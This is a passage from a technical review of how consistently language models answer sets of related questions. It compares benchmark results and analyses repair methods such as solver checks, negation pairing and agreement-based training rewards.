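These rates count only contradictions, so they don't measure the drop. A model that wrongly denies a premise isn't counted, but its all-correct score for that set would be zero. The rates are still high for a model that is good at single questions. Suppose a set has three premises and one conclusion, and the model judges each correctly 95% of the time, independently. It would accept all the premises and deny the conclusion in 0.95³ × 0.05, or 4.3%, of sets. A rate of 17% or more suggests that the conclusions are much harder than the premises.

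Salla and colleagues used a solver to check whether models' answers to sets of about five questions on the same premises were coherent. Without being asked to reason step by step, five models answered between 74% and 80% of the questions correctly, and between 46% and 56% of their sets were coherent. DeepSeek-R1 scored highest on both measures, with 80% and 56%. Since a fully correct set is also coherent, its all-correct rate can be at most 56%, at least 24 points below its accuracy on individual questions. If its errors were independent, the all-correct rate would be about 32%.

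Another table in the same paper gives different starting scores for two of the models. It lists DeepSeek-R1 at 68% accuracy and 62% coherent sets, and Qwen2.5-72B at 65% and 58% instead of 79% and 55%. Both models have lower accuracy but higher coherence in this table. That is possible, because the two measures can move separately, but it leaves the size of the gap between them very uncertain. For Qwen2.5-72B, the gap is 24 points in one table and seven in the other.

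### Putting things in order

In *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks*, Lin, Tao and colleagues (June 2025) tested 12 models on relations in time, space and families. In the time tests, a model answered which item came first for every pair in a list of 20. Its answers are coherent if one order of the 20 items fits all of them, which is impossible if the model puts A before B, B before C and C before A.

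The inconsistency score is the number of answers that conflict with the best order found, divided by the number of pairs. Finding the best possible order is generally too slow, so the method sorts the items by how many others the model placed before them, which makes the score an upper estimate. A model that always replied "before" would get the maximum of 100%, because it would place A before B and B before A for every pair.

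When the prompt supplies the facts, the score becomes a plain error rate. In one test, the model receives the positions of 20 places on an invented map, either as coordinates or as a chain of steps from each place to the next. In another, it receives ten family relations among 11 people and has to work out the others. The map scores below are for east and west.

| Model | Dates: art | Dates: ancient | Dates: recent | Map, from coordinates | Map, from steps | Family |
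|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.7% | 9.5% | 1.1% | 0% | 26.7% | 9.8% |
| GPT-4o | 4.2% | 13.7% | 1.1% | 0% | 72.7% | 13.7% |
| o4-mini | 14.7% | 14.7% | 3.7% | 0% | 0% | 2.0% |
| o1-mini | 21.9% | 36.8% | 14.5% | 0.5% | 6.3% | 8.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 23.9% | 25.9% | 27.0% | 59.5% | 76.2% | 68.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 21.2% | 57.1% | 63.0% | 62.6% | 70.4% | 8.8% |

The first three columns measure coherence and the last three measure errors, so values should be compared only within each group. Even within a group, the ranking of the models changes. o4-mini is the best of these models at working out relations from given facts, but it is less coherent than GPT-4o about dates. Reasoning can combine facts, but it can't supply a date that the model has not learned well, and the model may then use a different date in each comparison.

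The error rates for the map from steps are suspiciously high, with three of these six models above 70%, when guessing between east and west would be wrong about half the time. Either these models systematically reverse the direction, or the scores use a different denominator from the one in the paper's formula. On a real map of the United States, some of the errors occurred because many models mishandled negative longitudes such as −82°E and −91°E.

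Lin and colleagues do not report an all-correct rate, which would not be very informative for a list of 20 items. Such a list has 190 pairs, so DeepSeek-R1's score of 1.1% on recent dates means that two answers were inconsistent with the rest. All-or-nothing scoring would give that list zero, the same as a list from a model that guesses. GPT-4o had one perfect result, with no contradictions in its comparisons of 20 US cities.

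### Why older tests look solved

*LogiConBench* reports a result that seems inconsistent with these findings. GPT-5 and Grok 4 Fast, both from 2025, exceed 95% accuracy on older datasets for logical consistency, including the fact-checking statements of Ghosh and colleagues and the statement sets of Song and colleagues. But on LogiConBench's own harder task, the best model, GPT-5, succeeds only 34% of the time.

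The older datasets mostly test one judgment at a time, such as whether a statement is true or whether a set of statements contains a contradiction. A model that gets 95% of single judgments right is still expected to get all five right in only 77% of sets of five. A dataset can therefore be too easy for testing single answers and still produce a sizeable drop once someone groups its questions and scores each group as a whole.

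LogiConBench's two main tasks are judging a single combination of true and false, which is of this older kind, and listing every logically possible combination, which is harder. With two statements there are four combinations to consider, and with five there are 32. A single mistake makes the whole list wrong, so the score on the listing task works like an all-correct rate over many judgments.

GPT-5's scores on the two tasks provide a check on this. Both columns of scores below come from prompts with three worked examples that included the reasoning. The prediction is the accuracy on single judgments raised to the power of the number of combinations.

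| Statements | Combinations | Single judgments right | Predicted exact lists | Observed exact lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 93.2% | 75% | 41.3% |
| 3 | 8 | 92.4% | 53% | 50.5% |
| 4 | 16 | 93.0% | 31% | 29.9% |
| 5 | 32 | 89.7% | 3% | 15.5% |

For three and four statements, the prediction is within three points of the result. The 34% average is therefore largely what one would expect from a model that judges each combination correctly about 93% of the time. The comparison is rough, because the single judgments were split evenly between coherent and contradictory combinations, and the real mixture differs. With five statements, GPT-5 does better than predicted, probably because every combination in some sets is easy.

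GPT-5 lists the right combinations for only 41.3% of the pairs of statements, which is strange because two statements should be the easiest case. The labelling problems described earlier may be part of the reason. A person could check 50 of these pairs by hand in an afternoon.

The results for weaker models need even more careful interpretation. Most of these models score under 1% on the harder task, partly because of formatting errors. The grader could read only 13% of Grok 4 Fast's lists for two statements. GPT-4o, with no worked examples, got 33% of the single judgments on two statements right. Random guessing would get 50%, so many of its answers were probably unreadable too.

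Claude 3.5 Haiku was also biased towards judging combinations coherent. With five statements and no worked examples, it recognised 95.1% of the coherent combinations and 2.4% of the contradictory ones. Its average of 48.75% is close to the 50% expected from random guessing, but it would score at most 2.4% on a test that paired each coherent combination with a contradictory one and required both answers to be right.

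### Larger and newer models

Larger models are not reliably more coherent. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (September 2026) examined the probabilities that models assign to related statements. In all three model families it covers, larger models often did worse on transitivity (if A is before B and B is before C, then A is before C) and on simple implication. This result is about how models distribute probability and does not show that larger models reason worse overall. *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models* (2026) also found that size alone did not make models' beliefs more consistent. Further training on code and mathematics did, but models with that training also made more logical errors.

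Tests with several stages give some idea of how recent models do on realistic work. *Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?* (2026), also from September, had models assess the risk of bias in medical studies, from detailed judgments through separate areas of bias to an overall verdict. The scores are the share of cases with complete consistency at each level and over the whole chain:

| Model | Detailed judgments | Areas of bias | Overall verdict | Whole chain |
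|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.0% | 46.8% | 99.6% | 45.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 90.6% | 38.9% | 94.2% | 38.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.4% | 31.7% | 100% | 29.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 84.0% | 28.1% | 96.2% | 23.8% |

The table suggests that the low scores for the whole chain come mainly from failures on the areas of bias. The chain can never score higher than its weakest level, and for the first three models it is within two points of that limit. Nearly all the failures are therefore in cases that already fail on the areas of bias. Perfecting the other two levels would raise Gemini 3.1 Pro's score by at most 1.7 points. This explanation is simpler than the paper's, which attributes the low scores to small errors in the detailed judgments that compound in later steps.

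In *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (2026), from the same month, errors do compound over the rounds of a guessing game. Yes-or-no questions must single out one Wikipedia summary from a collection. Each answer should halve the number of candidates, so a collection of 16 takes four rounds, and one wrong answer can lose the game. Claude Opus 5 answered wrongly in 3.3% to 20.8% of rounds, depending on the size of the collection, compared with 0% to 3.5% for five other leading models. With 16 summaries, it gave at least one wrong answer in five of eight games, while the other five models gave none in 40 games. An error rate of 20.8% per round would produce at least one wrong answer in 61% of four-round games, close to the five in eight observed. But with only eight games, the true share could be anywhere from about 31% to 86%.

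In the newest study, *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) gave seven models 1,590 prompts each in October and checked whether their probability estimates were coherent. Suppose a model reads some records and estimates a 40% chance that a pianist trained in Paris. It estimates a 70% chance that she is French if she trained there and a 20% chance if she did not. To be coherent, its estimate of the overall chance that she is French must be 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2, or 40%.

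GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were the most coherent, with average deviations of 0.08 and 0.12 in log-odds, or about two and three percentage points near a probability of 50%. More reasoning was not associated with more coherence. The most coherent models used 400 to 500 tokens of reasoning per answer, while three less coherent ones used 4,400 to 7,200. The deviations are averages over all prompts, so a model with an average of two points can still be far off on a few of them. A worst-case score would need the largest deviation within each group of related estimates.

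## Testing whether a change to the system narrows the drop

The drop can narrow because the system got worse, or because it got better at single questions while its errors stayed as scattered as before. A tester has to rule out both before crediting a new training method or repair step with making the system's answers more consistent. The new version might also have become coherent by declining to answer, or by repeating the same mistake throughout a set of related questions.

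### Comparing two versions on the same sets

Both versions should answer the same question sets under the same system prompt, temperature and reasoning setting, because Subramaniam found that answers shift with the configuration. The tester then resamples whole sets, keeping both versions' answers to each set together, and computes the difference between the versions in each round.

Suppose the old version gets 210 of 350 sets entirely right and the new one gets 234, a gain of 6.9 points. The new version passed 40 sets that the old one failed, and failed 16 that the old one passed. The 95% margin of error on the gain is 4.1 points. Treating the scores as coming from two unrelated collections of sets would give a margin of 7.1 points, too wide to detect the improvement.

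If the change involves training, the tester should also repeat the training from several random starting points, because resampling the sets doesn't measure how much the result varies by chance between training runs.

### Allowing for higher accuracy

With four questions per set, raising accuracy from 83% to 86% raises the independence baseline from 47.5% to 54.7%. The expected drop narrows from 35.5 to 31.3 points, although nothing has changed in how the errors fall. The size of this effect depends on how strongly errors gather in the same sets:

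| How errors fall | All-correct rate at 83% accuracy | All-correct rate at 86% | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread out as far as possible | 32.0% | 44.0% | 12.0 |
| Independent | 47.5% | 54.7% | 7.2 |
| Within-set correlation of 0.3 | 61.5% | 67.3% | 5.8 |
| Gathered in the fewest sets | 83.0% | 86.0% | 3.0 |

The tester should use the row that best fits the old version's observed all-correct rate. The accuracy-adjusted gain is the observed rise in that rate minus the rise predicted from accuracy alone. For list answers with partial credit, the tester can replace the baseline with the average worst-case score after shuffling, computed separately for each version.

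An adjusted gain of zero means that any other way of raising accuracy by the same amount would probably have done as well. The change still helps users, who get more sets without an error.

### Refusals, unfamiliar rules and cost

A version can become more coherent but less useful by replying "cannot be determined" more often. The tester should report how often each version gives this reply, separately for questions that have a definite answer and questions that don't.

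A version of the system trained on one kind of rule also needs a test on other kinds. If the training data paired questions with their negations, the test should include contrapositives or changed constraints. An average can hide a loss on these other rules, as it did for the models trained on Freebase statements.

Many repair methods call the model several times per question, so the old version should get a similar number of calls, for example by voting over repeated answers. Another simple baseline is to increase reasoning effort, which raised GPT-5.4-mini's all-correct rate on CRTBench by 25 points.

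### Training on related questions

Zhong and colleagues tested whether training on whole question sets helps more than training on unrelated questions. Both training collections had 2,695 questions. One took a single question from each set, while the other took entire sets until it reached the same total, which at about four questions per set is roughly 660 sets. They trained retrieval-based systems on each collection:

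| Setting and score | Training questions | Per-question | Worst-case | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed, set F1 | Unrelated | 56.2 | 28.2 | 28.0 |
| Closed, set F1 | Related | 55.7 | 28.6 | 27.1 |
| Open, precision at 10 | Unrelated | 27.0 | 1.6 | 25.4 |
| Open, precision at 10 | Related | 26.3 | 11.7 | 14.6 |

In the closed setting, the worst-case score differs by 0.4 points. The paper gives no spread for this experiment, but the same kind of system trained on all the data had a standard deviation of 1.1 in worst-case F1 across five runs, so the 0.4-point difference is not evidence of an effect. The amount of training data seems to matter much more, since training on all 11,000 questions gave a worst-case F1 of 37.9.

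The claim that related questions help depends on the open setting, where the worst-case score rises by 10.1 points. Higher accuracy does not explain the rise, because the per-question score fell slightly. The rise is more than four times the standard deviation of 2.3 measured on the full data, but runs with a quarter of the data may vary more.

The worst-case score of 1.6 is oddly low. It is 6% of the per-question score, compared with 44% after related training and 63% after training on all the data. A question with any right name among the first ten scores at least 10, so in at least 84% of the sets, the system must have found no right name for at least one question. A misprint is unlikely because the printed drop of 25.4 agrees with 1.6, but one bad training run could produce such a result. Five runs of each condition would show whether it did.

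The experiment also doesn't show whether the benefit extends to new kinds of rules, because the training and test sets come from the same procedure. Training on sets without negation and testing on sets with it would be a harder test.

### Repairing contradictions between answers

Other methods revise the model's answers without changing the model. Many use natural-language inference, in which a model predicts whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it, or does neither. *Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference* (2022) introduced ConCoRD, which uses such a model to estimate the constraints between pairs of answers. Because ConCoRD compares answers in pairs, it would miss the conflict in the train example from Song and colleagues.

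*Logical Consistency Under Pressure* proposes Consistency-Guided Decoding, which also uses natural-language inference to find and repair contradictions without further training. On ConsistencyBench, it raised set consistency by an average of 6.6 points across 17 models and accuracy by an average of 2.8.

If set consistency is the share of sets answered entirely correctly, the 2.8-point accuracy gain could explain most of its 6.6-point rise. With the test's average of 3.9 questions per set, that accuracy gain raises the independence baseline by 4.1 points for a model that starts at 70%, by 6.0 points at 80%, and by 6.7 points at GPT-4.1's 83%. For starting accuracies between 70% and 80%, this is roughly 60% to 90% of the 6.6 points. Knowing the models' average accuracy would narrow the range. If set consistency only means freedom from contradiction, the calculation doesn't apply, and the repairs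 may have produced sets that are coherent but wrong.

The largest gain was 19.7 points, for GPT-4o. A model that starts at 80% accuracy would need to become about eight points more accurate to gain that much from accuracy alone, so the method may do more for GPT-4o than raise its accuracy. But the largest of 17 results is usually partly due to luck.

Such methods can change a correct answer to match a wrong one. Suppose a model correctly says in one answer that David Fray was born in Tarbes, but says in another that he was born in Paris. Changing the first answer to match the second removes the contradiction but leaves both answers wrong. Consistency-Guided Decoding raises accuracy on average, which suggests that it corrects wrong answers more often than it spoils correct ones. This may not be true of other methods. According to *From Self-Check to Consensus* (Zhang, Zang and Kainz, 2025),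 methods in which a model reflects on its answers or several models debate often favour consistency over accuracy.

### Checking answers with a solver

Salla and colleagues use a solver to find the contradictions. In an example based on one of theirs, a room would be over capacity if Meetings A and B overlapped. The model says that the meetings can overlap, and later that the room's capacity is respected. The method works as follows:

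1. The model turns each answer into a formula. Write O for "the meetings overlap" and C for "capacity is respected". The two answers become O and C, a "no" would become "not O" or "not C", and "unknown" adds no formula.
2. After each answer, a solver tests whether the premises and all the formulas so far can be true together. The premises include "if O, then not C", so here they can't.
3. The solver picks out a group of formulas that already conflict, in this case O and C.
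4. The model sees the conflict and proposes a revision. It can change its latest answer, weaken the formula, or withdraw earlier answers, and the method prefers to withdraw as few as possible. It accepts a revision only if everything can then be true together. After two failed attempts, the latest answer becomes "unknown".

The benchmark has 390 cases, each with a set of premises and related questions. These are the results for DeepSeek-R1:

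| Method | Accuracy | Coherent sets |
|---|---|---|
| One direct answer per question | 80% | 56% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 84% | 60% |
| Vote over 20 answers | 86% | 63% |
| Solver check without repair | 82% | 88% |
| Solver check with repair | 85% | 94% |

Voting is a useful control because it reaches about the same accuracy as solver repair. It takes longer to run, and the share of coherent sets is 31 percentage points lower than with solver repair, so higher accuracy can't explain solver repair's gain in coherence.

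But the method enforces the same property that the score measures. Salla and colleagues write that it "directly optimizes the global metrics", so a rise to 94% mainly shows that the software works as intended. The result also depends on the formulas matching the English answers, which they did about 93% of the time in a manual check. A stricter test would have someone else translate the final answers into formulas.

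The all-correct rate, which the paper doesn't report, is harder to improve. With about five questions per set and independent errors, the rate would rise from 32% to 44%, while the share of sets that are coherent but contain a wrong answer would rise from 24% to 50%. Even if the errors were concentrated in as few sets as possible, at least 9% of sets would be coherent but contain a wrong answer after repair, because at most 85% can be entirely right.

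"Unknown" answers also need checking. Replacing conflicting answers with "unknown" raised the average share of coherent sets across five models from 52% to 84%, and the full repair procedure raised it to 91%, so most of the improvement came from withdrawing answers. Yet Salla and colleagues report that the share of "unknown" answers hardly changed.

Those results are difficult to reconcile. In the second comparison, the check without repair made 30 more of every 100 DeepSeek-R1 sets coherent. Each of those sets needs at least one answer changed to "unknown", and 100 sets contain about 510 answers, so the share of "unknown" answers should rise by about six percentage points. The reported rise is only one point, from 18% to 19%. Unless many other answers changed from "unknown" to a definite answer, one of the figures is wrong.

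*LogicVault* describes a similar method that stores earlier answers as formulas and sends conflicting ones back to the model. The method reduced contradictions by 78% across six models. It also raised accuracy on single questions in three existing logic tests, which is better evidence of improvement because the solver doesn't enforce accuracy.

### Asking a question and its negation together

In *Compositional Consistency-Guided Decoding for Three-Way Logical Question Answering*, Huang, Hou and colleagues (2026) ask the model about each statement and its negation. If only one answer is definite, they ask about the other again, and if that answer is still unknown, they infer it from the definite one. If both answers stay unknown, they ask two yes-or-no questions about what the premises imply. If two definite answers conflict, the model chooses between them.

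The method was tested on 204 examples from FOLIO, a logic test, using its formulas rather than its English sentences. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 63.7% to 68.1%, a gain of 4.4 points (95% interval 1.5 to 7.4). Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 42.2% to 49.0%, a gain of 6.8 points (95% interval 3.4 to 10.3). Both intervals come from resampling that kept the two versions' answers to each example together.

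The low starting scores partly reflect a prompt that didn't allow written reasoning. Claude answered "unknown" to 75.5% of the examples, which makes the change in those answers especially important:

| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Single question | With negation |
|---|---|---|
| Definite answers | 50 | 84 |
| Definite answers that are right | 30 | 52 |
| Undetermined examples given a definite answer | 13 | 21 |

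On balance, the method produced 34 more definite answers, 22 right and 12 wrong. Eight of the 12 additional wrong answers were on undetermined examples, which the premises don't settle. For GPT-5.2, the number of undetermined examples given a definite answer stayed at eight.

The method averaged between four and five calls per example, and Huang and colleagues didn't compare it with voting over the same number of answers. An earlier version with three calls did no better than a single call on their development examples, so extra calls don't guarantee a gain.

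If the system reports both answers to a negation pair from the same run, the answers are always consistent, so the drop for these pairs is zero by design. Negation pairs then can't show whether the model has become more consistent in general, so a tester would need to use other rules, such as contrapositives or chains of several statements.

### Rewarding agreement across rewordings

*Improving Consistency in Retrieval Augmented Systems With Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) trains the model that writes the answers in a retrieval-based system. The method, Con-RAG, samples four answers to each of six rewordings of a question. It rewards an answer for resembling the answers to the other rewordings, as measured by shared words and, for long answers, shared word pairs. It also rewards accuracy when correct answers are available.

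The paper separates the two sources of disagreement by giving the model the same passages for every rewording. The table shows how often another model judged pairs of answers from Llama 3.1 8B to agree:

| Test | Overlap of retrieved passages | Agreement, separate searches | Agreement, same passages | Agreement after training, separate searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 32.5% | 77.8% | 88.5% | 91.3% |
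| HotpotQA | 46.0% | 62.5% | 71.9% | 73.6% |
| MuSiQue | 36.6% | 48.2% | 69.7% | 72.3% |
| Natural Questions | 38.9% | 53.2% | 68.2% | 59.3% |

On MuSiQue, using identical passages removes about two-fifths of the disagreement, so the rest comes from the model's sensitivity to wording. On the first three tests, training raises agreement above the level the untrained model reached with identical passages.

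A comparison of rewards on TriviaQA, with the smaller model Qwen 2.5 3B, helps to separate agreement from accuracy:

| Reward | Exact-match accuracy | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 42.0% | 73.0% |
| Accuracy only | 54.0% | 75.0% |
| Agreement only | 51.5% | 79.0% |
| Both | 60.0% | 81.8% |

Rewarding accuracy alone raises agreement by two points, whereas rewarding agreement alone raises it by six, even though accuracy improves less. Higher accuracy therefore doesn't fully explain the agreement reward's effect. However, the paper gives no margins of error, and most of its accuracy figures are whole percentages, which suggests about 100 test questions per collection. Small changes, such as the fall from 61% to 59% on Natural Questions, could easily be due to chance.

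The reward for agreement doesn't depend on the truth. If three of four answers to the other rewordings say that Fray was born in Paris, "Paris" gets a higher reward than "Tarbes", and training makes the mistake more stable. The paper argues that consistent errors are better than inconsistent ones because they are more predictable. But inconsistent errors may be better for a user who asks twice, since two different answers at least warn of a possible mistake. The paper acknowledges that a consistently wrong system may seem more authoritative.

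Without an accuracy reward, a model could learn to give the same empty answer to every question. To prevent this, Con-RAG penalises moving too far from the original model. Warning signs of this problem are shorter answers and rising word overlap while judged agreement or accuracy falls. Ordinary training on reference answers produced this pattern on Natural Questions, where word overlap rose from 14.2% to 37.1% but judged accuracy fell from 61% to 22%.

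The benefit carried over to ELI5, another collection of long-answer questions, where a model trained on Natural Questions answered more consistently (69.5%, compared with 62.8% without training) with no change in accuracy. But both tests use only rewordings, and a model that has learned to ignore small differences in wording might also ignore "not". A tester should therefore include sets with changed constraints before using this kind of training.

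### Checking each name against each constraint

For list questions like RoMQA's, a natural approach is to check every candidate answer against each constraint. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Inter-Passage Verification for Multi-evidence Multi-answer QA*, have a model read 200 passages one at a time and collect every candidate. The system then checks whether each candidate is the right kind of thing and meets each constraint, usually after fetching one more passage per constraint. It turns negative constraints into positive questions. For "not born in Paris", it asks whether each person was born in Paris and removes those who were.

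On RoMQA's 7,000 development questions, this change raised average F1 from 8.4 to 15.8 with Llama 3.1 8B and from 14.4 to 19.2 with the 70B version. Chen and colleagues describe RoMQA as a test of robustness but report no worst-case scores.

The averages don't show whether the worst-case score rose. With the 8B model, the checks raised precision from 6.5% to 15.4% but lowered recall, the share of correct answers found, from 44.2% to 32.1%. If the checks remove every correct name from one list, that list scores 0 and so does the whole set, even when the other lists improve.

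The answer key further complicates the comparison because 48 of 100 sampled RoMQA answers marked wrong were not clear errors. In 26 cases, the key lacked a correct answer. Grouping the existing answers by question set would give the missing worst-case scores without running the models again.
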